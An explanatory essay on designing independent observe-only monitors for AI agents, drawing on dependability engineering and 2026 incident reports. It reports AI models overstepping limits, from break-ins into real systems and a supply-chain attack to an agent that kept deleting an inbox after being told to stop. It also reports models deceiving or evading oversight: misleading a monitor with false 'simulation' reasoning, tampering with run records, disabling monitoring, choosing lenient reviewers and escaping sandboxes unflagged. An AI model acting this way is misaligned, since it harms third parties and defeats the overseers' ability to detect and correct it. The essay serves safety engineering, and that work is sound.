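# Architectures of Independent Runtime Monitors for AI Systems

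## What an observe-only monitor is

A runtime monitor is a program or device that watches another system while that system runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Some aircraft carry simple monitors that check their more complex subsystems, and AI companies now use monitors on AI agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. An observe-only monitor receives a copy of the system's signals and can raise an alarm, but it has no way to change what the system does.

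Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its servers' configuration. An engineer asks the agent to remove old firewall rules from the test servers. The agent, a large language model connected to software tools, looks up the test servers in the company's inventory, issues commands, reads the results and continues until it has finished. A monitor on another machine receives a copy of every command and every tool result. If something looks harmful, the monitor sends an alarm to the engineer on duty. The monitor cannot hold back a command, reverse one or switch the agent off.

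The agent here is the monitored system. The agent and the monitor are each a channel, a complete path from input to output or verdict that can fail as a unit. The agent's channel runs from the request through the inventory and the language model to the commands, and the monitor's runs from the copied signals to the alarm. The response path consists of the people and software that receive the alarm and act on it: the paging software, the engineer on duty, and the tools for reversing a change.

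*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analysed the aircraft version of this design, in which an "operational channel" does all the work and a monitor channel can signal an alarm. When the monitor signals, other equipment ignores the system's output, so the alarm turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which some larger system generally has to make up for.

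An alarm is useless if it reaches nobody. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a case much like the server example in an April 2026 risk report. Its model Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. An automated monitor flagged both exchanges, but a second-stage filter kept the flags from reaching the researchers who review such cases, probably because the filter concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

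### Faults, errors and failures

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the standard engineering definitions of failure, fault and error. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. A fault is the cause of a failure, and may be a design mistake or a failed component. The fault leads to the failure through an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state.

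In the server example, someone may have forgotten to update the inventory when a machine moved from testing to production. The stale entry is the fault. The agent reads it and adds the machine to its list of targets, which is the error. The failure occurs when the agent removes the firewall rules from a server that customers are using. A monitor that compares the agent's targets with live traffic could raise an alarm at the error, before any damage, while one that reads only the results of commands can't raise an alarm until the failure has occurred.

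Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same chain as movement among four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Fault tolerance returns a system from error to OK. Failure management steers it towards safe failure, as when a failed train comes to a halt, and resilience covers recovery from unsafe failure. An observe-only monitor can only raise an alarm so that somebody else can make these moves, and the alarm's value depends largely on how early in the chain it comes.

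A monitor can go wrong in two ways. A missed failure, which Littlewood and Rushby call Type 1, occurs when the monitored system fails and the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm, which they call Type 2, occurs when the monitor raises an alarm but the system has not failed. A monitor's coverage is the share of the system's failures that it catches. Adding a monitor to a system introduces the risk of false alarms.

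A monitor can make both kinds of mistake even when it works as designed, because it checks a measurable property that stands in for failure. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 checked for malfunctions of an avionics bus, a link that carries flight data. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty bus. But the aircraft was in a succession of stalls, and the roll rates were real. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. A server monitor with a rule against bulk deletion has the same weakness. It will raise an alarm at a legitimate clean-up, but not when the agent makes a wrong change to one line on a crucial machine.

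### Observing, blocking, taking over and auditing

Unlike a blocking monitor, an observe-only monitor does not make an operation wait. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes observation events, which report an agent's activity and let it proceed, from decision events, which hold an operation until the monitors return their verdicts. A monitor can receive notice of a command before the command runs and still be only an observer, if nothing holds the command in the meantime.

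A blocking monitor lets an action go ahead only after approving it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the process, using the older name "reference monitor". The agent proposes a command *t* while its environment is in state *s*. The monitor suspends the command and computes the resulting state, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ gives each command's effect. If the policy rejects *s′*, the monitor discards the command, the environment stays in state *s*, and the agent receives feedback so it can try something else.

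Ferrando proves that such an arrangement keeps every completed effect within the safety rules, given four conditions:

- Every effect passes through a point that can hold it.
- Checks and effects happen one at a time, so that each check applies to the actual state of affairs.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe operation while it waits.
- A rejection, or a breakdown of the monitor, stops the operation.

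An observe-only monitor cannot hold a command before it runs, so the proof does not apply to it. However accurate its verdicts are, they do not guarantee that a harmful command will not run. If the monitor crashes, the agent carries on, whereas the operator of a blocking monitor chooses beforehand whether a crash stops the agent's work or lets it go through unchecked.

In return, the company gets an agent that never waits for the monitor's verdict and need never learn of it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends a pattern called silent monitoring for tests of AI agents for these reasons. A one-way link sends the monitor a record of the agent's actions, including its tool calls and network traffic, and the monitor reports its findings to the people running the test or to authorised controls. The agent cannot read the findings or alter the records. A capable agent that received the findings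 could work out what the evaluators are looking for and change its behaviour, and a blocked command inevitably reveals some of the same information. In Anthropic's limited experiments with one blocking classifier, the model Claude Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action another way.

Because an observe-only monitor doesn't block actions, harm can occur before anyone responds. Anthropic relies on after-the-fact monitoring mainly where people can reverse the consequences, or where the damage is small compared with the value of catching the behaviour. Deleted firewall rules fit that description if someone restores them within minutes, but a leak of customer data while the rules are missing does not.

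Lu's authorised controls can stop a run, but the monitor behind them still only observes as long as the power to stop lies outside it and follows conditions that people have set in advance. The distinction between observing and controlling weakens when machinery acts on every alarm without any further check, as it did on Flight 903.

A controller that takes over goes beyond blocking by issuing its own commands. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an unmanned aircraft's conventional guidance system overrides the AI when the aircraft reaches the edge of its permitted airspace. Companies run several kinds of safeguard side by side. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks a suspected escape from a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also describes automated monitors that read the transcripts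 of completed evaluations.

A monitor examines a system under the conditions that arise in use, including those that auditors did not think to test before deployment. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe, and they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its bounds.

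Anthropic then ran its monitors over the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied most closely. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the "auto mode" of its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents, and an offline monitor, which blocks nothing, would have flagged two. The comparison favours the new blocking monitors because Anthropic built them for this kind of behaviour after the first incidents came to light. It also understates what an alarm alone could have done, since the runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in if a monitor had raised an alarm during the run.

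### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call a monitor independent may mean any of three things, and a monitor can have one of them without the others.

Separation means that neither the monitor nor the monitored system can disrupt the other. The server monitor is separate if it runs on its own machine, the agent has no account there, and a crash on either side leaves the other running. Software boundaries may not provide this separation. For example, Ferrando's system can limit which fields of an event each monitor receives, but this does not isolate malicious code running in the same process.

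Diversity means making the channels deliberately different in design, training data, model or evidence. The company could build its monitor on another developer's model, write it as a list of fixed rules, or feed it the servers' own logs instead of the agent's account of what it did.

Failure independence is the statistical property that one channel's failure does not change the probability of the other's. In symbols, P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*), where *A* is the event that the agent mishandles a task and *B* the event that the monitor would misjudge it. If the agent mishandles one change in a hundred, the monitor misjudges one in ten, and their failures are independent, then on average one change in a thousand is bad and goes unnoticed. If the monitor instead misjudges every change that the agent mishandles, the rate is one in a hundred, the same as with no monitor.

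Engineers can build separation and diversity into a system, but neither guarantees failure independence, which depends on how the channels behave once built. Suppose that the monitor runs on a separate machine, behind a one-way link, but uses the same base model as the agent (the base model is the large trained network on which a developer builds a product). Both copies learned from the same outdated manual that a certain command removes only unused firewall rules, when in the current version it removes all of them. If the agent issues the command, the monitor finds nothing wrong because it has the same mistaken knowledge, so both channels fail from one cause despite their complete separation.

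A different base model might fix that fault, but if both channels rely on the same stale inventory, they can still both mistake a production server for a test server. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) discusses both causes of failure, a shared model and a shared input, in monitors that approve payments.

In one of the Claude incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's offline monitor ran separately from the agent and on a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. The transcript included the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. The monitor accepted this description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls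 and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Nobody had tampered with the monitor; the agent's mistake reached it through its ordinary input.

However, removing the reasoning does not help in every case. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised flags because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it, and the actions alone triggered no flags.

Littlewood and Rushby observe that versions developed "independently" cannot be expected to fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm failure independence in a given system. A claim that a monitor is independent therefore deserves little weight until it is clear which kind of independence the speaker means.

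### Why AI systems need monitors

For a conventional safety system, engineers gain most of their confidence from understanding the design and use tests to support it. They cannot do this for a learned system, because training sets millions or billions of numerical weights by experiment, and nobody understands the result well enough to show that it will behave properly in all circumstances. Testing cannot make up for this lack of understanding when failures must be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else about it is certain, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. Supporting a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours, roughly the rate required in commercial aviation for catastrophic failures, would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

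A server agent does not have to meet aviation's standard. If the target is one failure per thousand changes, testing begins to look practical. Testers would still have to draw cases at random from realistic work, reproduce the real environment, judge every outcome correctly and assume that the future will resemble the past. That last assumption is risky for an agent whose software and tasks change every month. A monitor avoids part of this difficulty because it only has to judge the cases that occur.

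An observe-only monitor fully avoids the difficulty of assuring an opaque AI system only if engineers can analyse the monitor itself. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems whose guards use no AI, which engineers can therefore assure by ordinary means, from systems whose guards depend on AI. The server monitor could be of either sort. A fixed rule that raises an alarm at any change outside working hours is easy to verify but catches little. Judging whether a change matches what the engineer asked for probably requires a language model, which would make the monitor opaque too.

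Bloomfield and Rushby treat this choice as part of a larger one about how much to trust the AI. Under their dependability perspective, designers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard it, ending in conventional components that engineers can fully assure. Under their trustworthiness perspective, designers seek assurance in the AI itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. This distinction between the terms is Bloomfield and Rushby's own, as the field of dependability usually treats them as synonyms. They regard the perspectives as ends of a spectrum, with designers differing in how much they rely on the AI's own good behaviour.

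They stand near the dependability end, and complain that work at the other end often fails to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed that it will be prevented. The complaint is fair, because assurance means putting a bound on the rate of rare disasters, and better average behaviour does not do that. But they also concede that simple guards are often too crude. An assured emergency brake on a self-driving car can prevent forward collisions, but one American study sorted the accidents of human drivers into 37 categories. A guard that could recognise more of them would need to perceive the road about as well as the car does, which today requires machine learning.

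The Claude incidents strengthen the case for trustworthiness work. Anthropic measured how much its models distort evidence to justify continuing a task, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. A version of Mythos 5 that received more alignment training, in exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. The same fault misled the offline monitor, so training that reduces it in the agent should also reduce the misleading evidence the monitor receives. The scores come from simulated scenarios and an AI grader. In a simulated repeat of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models improved on this but still did so in 31% and 33%.

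## What a monitor can see, and how it is kept separate

A monitor can judge an AI system only from the evidence it receives, much of which comes from the system itself. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitored system as well as the monitor, and a monitor that works well on one agent may work badly on its successor.

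*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys monitors for the learned components that cars, drones and surgical robots use to interpret sensor data. It distinguishes internal monitors, which are part of the learned model, from external monitors, which work independently of it. For example, a classifier that can decline to label an unfamiliar object has an internal monitor. An internal monitor is not separate from the model, because retraining or corruption of the model can change the monitor too.

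Ferreira and colleagues sort external monitors by whether they read the model's input, its internal representation or its output. For an AI agent, it helps to separate the output into written reasoning and tool calls. A monitor can also read measurements of the outside world, which need not pass through the model.

### What each signal reveals

A monitor that reads the model's inputs can raise an alarm before the model produces any output. For a self-driving car, the inputs are mainly camera images. For the server agent, they are the engineer's request, the inventory and the result of each command. Ferreira and colleagues describe several kinds of input that cause problems. A dog may cross the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs. Fog or a faulty camera may degrade the image, and a pedestrian detector trained in summer may have to recognize people in winter clothes. Someone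 may paint black lines on the road so that the model mistakes them for a lane.

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, however, and models make mistakes on familiar ones, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing whether a monitor detects wrong predictions rather than unusual data. The monitored system also partly shapes its own inputs. An agent chooses which files to open and which queries to run, and the results become its next inputs. If the agent never requests the live traffic figures, its inputs won't show that customers are using the server.

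Outputs are easy to collect, and a monitor can check them for inconsistencies, such as a pedestrian who disappears from one video frame to the next. But the monitored system produces these outputs, so they can reflect its mistakes. Neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence, so a monitor can't simply rely on low confidence scores to find errors. An agent's closing message can also repeat the agent's mistakes. The server agent, relying on the stale inventory, may report that it changed only test servers. Ferrando notes that a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval.

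A neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output. A probe can read these and may detect information that the model never puts into words. Activations are probably harder for a model to shape deliberately than a message, because it doesn't produce them for a reader. Training does shape them, though, and a probe fitted to one version of a model may not work on the next. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its activations and must rely on the developer to run any probes. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products.

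Written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal an intention or a mistaken belief before the agent acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last. The monitored system writes this reasoning itself. A monitor can rely on it most when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate steps, because the model then has to write out at least part of its plan.

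A monitor can be misled even when it reads a model's full reasoning. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that trusted the reasoning to show what the model knew would have been wrong in those cases. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

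Tool calls are harder to fake because the agent needs them to act. The agent writes the command, but other software executes it and can record both the command and the result. If the agent has no unrecorded route to the server, it can't remove a firewall rule without issuing a command that this software can record. It can still split a harmful change into innocent-looking steps or bury it in a long script. Tool calls also reveal little about the agent's purpose, since a command that correctly cleans up a test server would damage a production server. A monitor must also distinguish attempts from effects. If the server refuses a command to change the firewall, the monitor should keep the attempt in its history but not count it as a completed change.

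Measurements of the outside world include traffic counts from the servers and distance readings from a robot's laser. The monitored system can change such a reading only by changing the world or by interfering with the instrument. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a person. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that the laser detects. This comparison requires no learned model. Few requirements translate so easily into sensor readings. A rule about pedestrians in a camera image is hard to express in raw pixels, and trying can produce monitors that are too cautious to use. Outside measurements may also come late, as when a sudden change in traffic shows that the agent has already removed the wrong rules.

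### Tapping the signals

In cars and aircraft, many small computers exchange messages over a shared bus. A bus monitor is an extra device on that bus that receives the messages and, if it only observes, sends none. Engineers can often add one without changing the software on the other computers, which is valuable when any change would require recertifying it. Because the monitor receives only what the computers transmit, it can't detect an error in a value that stays inside one of them, and if a computer transmits a wrong reading, the monitor receives that wrong reading.

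An AI agent's activity is spread over calls to the model, tools, stored data and sometimes other companies' agents, with no single bus that carries all of it. Ferrando therefore uses software adapters, each of which connects to one part of the agent's surroundings and turns the activity there into a stream of events. Every event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a time and some data. The adapters cover LangGraph (a framework for building agents), MCP (a protocol agents use to call tools) and A2A (a protocol they use to communicate with each other).

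An observe-only monitor needs only observation events, which, unlike decision events, do not hold up the operation. The company's configuration of the adapter determines which kind an event is, so an investigator cannot tell from the event's timing. An investigator reading the log after an accident would need to check the configuration before concluding that a monitor could have prevented it.

The stream is also incomplete. If a programmer connects the agent to a model provider without going through the framework, the adapter does not record those calls. If the agent delegates work to another company's agent, the monitor may receive status updates but nothing about how the other agent did the work. The monitor may also receive events out of order.

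Companies usually filter the stream before passing it to a monitor, to save money or protect private data. Ferrando works out how much they can remove. Let τ be a history of events, obs(τ) the part of it that reaches the monitor, and *b*(τ) the correct answer to the monitor's question, such as whether the agent has broken a rule. A monitor that always gives the correct answer can exist if and only if, for all possible histories τ and τ′:

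obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

If two histories look the same to the monitor but have different correct answers, the monitor must give both the same answer and will be wrong about one. If no such pair exists, each view has exactly one correct answer, which the monitor could in principle look up.

Suppose the company removes server names from the records for security reasons. No monitor, however capable its model, can then tell from those records whether a rule was deleted on a test server or a production server. It can raise an alarm in both cases, which catches the failure but also causes false alarms. A better solution is to replace each name with a trusted label, "test" or "production", as long as the label does not come from the stale inventory.

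Filtering can also make old events seem more recent. Suppose a rule requires a person's approval within the last six events. If the company filters out routine diagnostic events, the monitor counts fewer events since the approval and may accept it after it should have expired. Ferrando concludes that anyone who changes the filter must check the condition again, even if they only wanted to make the monitor faster.

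A complete record is of little use if nobody examines it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of its stored transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems. The first search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

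The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Filtering made a search of this size practical, but it depended on internet access leaving recognisable traces. The January transcript had existed for about seven months before anyone identified it as an incident.

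### Protecting the system from its monitor

The monitor and the monitored system must be protected from each other. A monitor that slows or corrupts the system can cause the kind of failure it was meant to detect, even if it has no authority to intervene.

In embedded systems, the main constraint on monitoring is usually time. Suppose a flight controller must finish a calculation every 10 milliseconds, and the calculation takes up to 8. Any monitoring code on the same processor, including the code that copies signals, must fit into the remaining 2 milliseconds in the worst case, or the controller will miss its deadline. If the monitor has its own processor, only the copying has to fit into that time. A bus monitor can avoid the copying too, because the messages are already on the bus, but engineers must still ensure that an electrical fault in the monitor can't disable the bus.

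Safety standards require this separation. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term "freedom from interference" for the absence of failures that spread from one element to another and could violate a safety requirement. Engineers have to consider interference through timing, memory and the exchange of data. IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems in nuclear power stations, requires isolation between a safety system and other equipment, so that a credible fault in that equipment can't stop the safety system from doing its job. The rule applies even to a computer that only displays readings from a reactor's protection system.

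A one-way link is a strong form of isolation. In a data diode, for example, one end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so the monitor has no physical means of sending anything back. This also means the monitor can't request a missing record. It can only detect the gap, for instance from a jump in serial numbers.

Server agents have looser deadlines, but a monitor can still slow them if the software that copies events waits whenever the monitor falls behind. Discarding events instead avoids slowing the agent, but the monitor loses evidence. Discarding is the right choice for an observe-only design, provided that the loss is visible. Ferrando's system marks a monitor as out of step after a gap in delivery, so that nobody relies on a verdict based on an incomplete history. A shared service can also undo the separation. For example, if the agent and monitor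 share a quota of calls to a model provider, a busy monitor can use up the quota and stop the agent.

### Protecting the monitor from the system

The monitored system can defeat a monitor by stopping it, by altering the records or by influencing its judgement.

Access controls deal with the first two. The server agent should not have permission to edit the log, and the tools should send their records directly to the monitor, since an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Security Institute's findings, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its model GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence of successful tampering with it.

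Influence is harder to prevent, because it travels through the signals the monitor is supposed to read. A one-way link still carries misleading explanations, such as Mythos 5's description of a real environment as a simulation. Knowing about the monitor can also change the signals an agent produces. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports. This is a good reason not to tell an agent about its monitor, although the agent may guess that it has one.

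A more hopeful idea is to let the agent report itself. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models would do so. They gave four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) tools for opening and closing a channel to an AI or human monitor. To open a channel, the model had to describe its misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the evidence.

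The tests used 50 cases for each of three kinds of misbehaviour. In the sycophancy cases, a planted hint might sway the model's answer to a mathematics or science question. The reward-hacking cases presented the hint as leaked material. In the bias cases, the model might tailor its advice to a personal attribute such as the user's age. Another model, GPT-5, read each full session and decided whether it warranted a report.

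When reporting was optional, the models reported on average about 16% of the cases that warranted a report. Requiring at least one tool call raised the figure to about 87%. Tying the model's evaluation to making a call raised it to about 147%, meaning that the models filed more reports than there were warranted cases. The extra reports all concerned minor misbehaviour, and the models never reported a high-severity case under any of these conditions.

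The models also tended to choose lenient monitors. In a version with an AI monitor and three human reviewers, described as junior, senior and lead, they sent most calls to the AI or the junior reviewer and almost none to the lead. When Golchin and Wetter made the first two calls to a model's chosen tool fail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro then disabled monitoring in 47% of runs of the two-channel version, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%.

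Golchin and Wetter interpret the low reporting as unwillingness, since all four models are skilled at using tools. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model may be able to call a reporting tool and still fail to recognise that a hint swayed its answer. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that models' reports on their own internal states are unreliable. The models' preference for lenient reviewers is harder to explain by a failure to recognise what influenced them. Golchin and Wetter also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that training agents to report their own scheming reduced undetected scheming by more than comparable external monitors did. Self-reports may therefore become a useful extra signal, but a monitor that the agent has to switch on, or can switch off, isn't separate from the agent.

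An observe-only monitor needs a way to show that it is still working, because a crashed monitor sends no alarms, just like one that has found nothing wrong. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends to another machine at regular intervals. If the monitor sends one every 10 seconds and the other machine raises an alarm after three missed messages, a crash goes unnoticed for about 30 seconds.

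*Doberman* (2026) describes a working example, a control system for small and medium-sized scientific experiments. Its central program, the Hypervisor, keeps a list of monitors, periodically exchanges "ping" and "pong" messages with them, and checks the heartbeats they record in a database. If a monitor stops responding, the Hypervisor tries to restart it, connecting remotely if the monitor runs on another machine. A company could supervise the server monitor in the same way, but the agent must have no access to the supervising program, because a program that can restart a monitor can generally also stop it.

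A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. The monitor may send heartbeats on time even if it receives no events or a later stage discards its alarms, as the second-stage filter did in the case of the deleted computing jobs at Anthropic. Operators can check more of the chain by occasionally inserting a harmless fake violation into the copied stream and seeing whether an alarm reaches the person on duty.

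### How informative the signals are now

Reading an agent's reasoning generally helps a monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced a measure of monitorability and a broad set of tests of three types. Intervention tests change the agent's task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour. Process tests concern how the agent reached its answer, and outcome-property tests concern a property of the result. In practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed those that read only actions. The leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

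Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, though it costs more to run. Giving a weak monitor more computing time also improved its results, and the improvement was steeper when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning.

The monitors did even better when they could ask the agent follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. An observe-only monitor can't question the agent during a run, because a question is an input to the monitored system. An investigator could question a separate copy of the model afterwards, using the stored transcript.

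These averages don't rule out cases like the one at Anthropic in which the agent's reasoning misled the monitor. Running the monitor on the record both with and without the reasoning would guard against this, but would take roughly twice the compute.

Researchers expected the value of written reasoning to decline. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts in AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. It examined five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training that makes models more honest. The report concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers preserve them, and recommended that developers track and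 report the changes.

Written reasoning would become a weaker signal if models became able to do harder tasks without writing anything down, or gained more control over what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced both abilities to ordinary ways of improving models. Better text prediction in the base model and certain changes of architecture can let a model do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, can increase its control over its written reasoning, as can training on text generated by other models. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

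Safety measures can also make a model's reasoning less revealing. Process supervision, which trains a model on the quality of its reasoning steps, may have this effect while making the model safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that the trade-off may prove worthwhile.

By December the AI Security Institute had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated. According to 凤凰网, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

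The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The experiment measured how well models can omit content when told to, and the institute gave no figures for how often they hide things in ordinary use.

In another experiment, the institute tested a monitor that read only actions by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted environments for running software). In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose, reached 32%.

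The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs in the test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs there. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure is better evidence of what the model can do than of how the released product behaves. But it does show that a company can't solve the problem of unreliable reasoning simply by monitoring tool calls instead. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

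Such tests are becoming harder to interpret. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test may give a monitor different signals in deployment. Still, the developers' own results point in the same direction as the institute's. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

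## What happens after the alarm

An observe-only monitor prevents harm only if someone or something else acts on its alarm in time. A slow or broken response path can therefore keep even an accurate monitor from preventing harm.

### The time available

Suppose that the server agent, relying on the stale inventory, issues a command that starts a script. The script removes firewall rules from one machine after another, and ten minutes later it reaches the production server. The company avoids the harm if:

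detection time + decision time + response time < time until harm

Detection time runs from the bad command to the alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm until the engineer chooses what to do, and response time runs from that choice until the response takes effect. The time until harm is also measured from the bad command.

A live monitor raises the alarm after 5 seconds. The engineer on duty needs 8 minutes to see the page, open the records and work out that the list of targets is wrong. The shutdown takes another minute. The total is 9 minutes and 5 seconds, so the company avoids the harm with 55 seconds to spare. The shutdown has to end the script as well as the agent, because the script, once started, keeps running without the agent.

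Now suppose the monitor reads the records in a batch once an hour. The decision and the shutdown still take 9 minutes, so the shutdown is in time only if the batch runs within one minute of the bad command. If bad commands come at random moments, that happens about one time in 60. On average, the batch runs 30 minutes after the command and the shutdown is complete after 39. By then the review can only help with investigation and repair. The company can restore the rules, check whether anyone broke in while they were missing, correct the inventory and look for other runs that relied on it.

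The engineer's decision takes up most of the 9 minutes in the live case. A monitor that took 1 second instead of 5 would save only 4 seconds, while an alarm that showed the engineer the target list beside the live traffic might save several minutes. The company can also have the monitor raise the alarm when the agent draws up its list, three minutes before the command, which gives the engineer three more minutes. Or the company can delay the harm, for instance by making the script pause between servers.

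Response times vary, so it isn't enough for the average response to come in time. The same engineer may take 8 minutes in the afternoon and 25 at night. If the monitor catches 90% of bad commands and the response comes in time for two-thirds of those, together they prevent only 60% of the failures.

If an agent sends a harmful email or submits a harmful web form, an alarm raised afterwards is too late to prevent the first harm. Other harm builds up slowly. During the Claude models' long break-ins, even an hourly review could have alerted a person well before they ended, provided that it read the transcripts of unfinished runs.

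### Whether a monitor needs its own means of stopping the system

Embedded-systems engineers often argue that a monitor must itself be able to stop the system. Their standard design, the monitor-actuator pattern, uses two processors on separate hardware. The actuator does the work, such as using the accelerator pedal's position to calculate how far to open a car's throttle. The monitor reads the actuator's inputs and outputs and checks that the outputs are reasonable. If the driver is braking and the actuator commands a wide-open throttle, the monitor resets the actuator or closes the throttle. It also intervenes if the actuator stops sending a regular signal that it is running.

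The monitor must be able to reset the actuator without relying on it. If the monitor could only send a reset request for the actuator's own software to carry out, a fault that froze the software would also disable the reset. Good practice is to give the monitor a direct hardware line that no defect in the actuator can block. DO-178B, a guideline for aircraft software, sets a similar condition, that the failure causing the hazard must not also disable the monitor or the protective mechanism.

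A typed instruction to stop is unreliable because it works only if the AI agent reads it and complies. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* retells an incident involving Summer Yue, the head of alignment at Meta Superintelligence. Yue's agent began deleting her entire email inbox and continued despite many attempts to stop it. By her account, she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. Yue knew about the problem while it was happening, so a better monitor would have helped her little. She needed a stop control within reach that did not depend on the agent.

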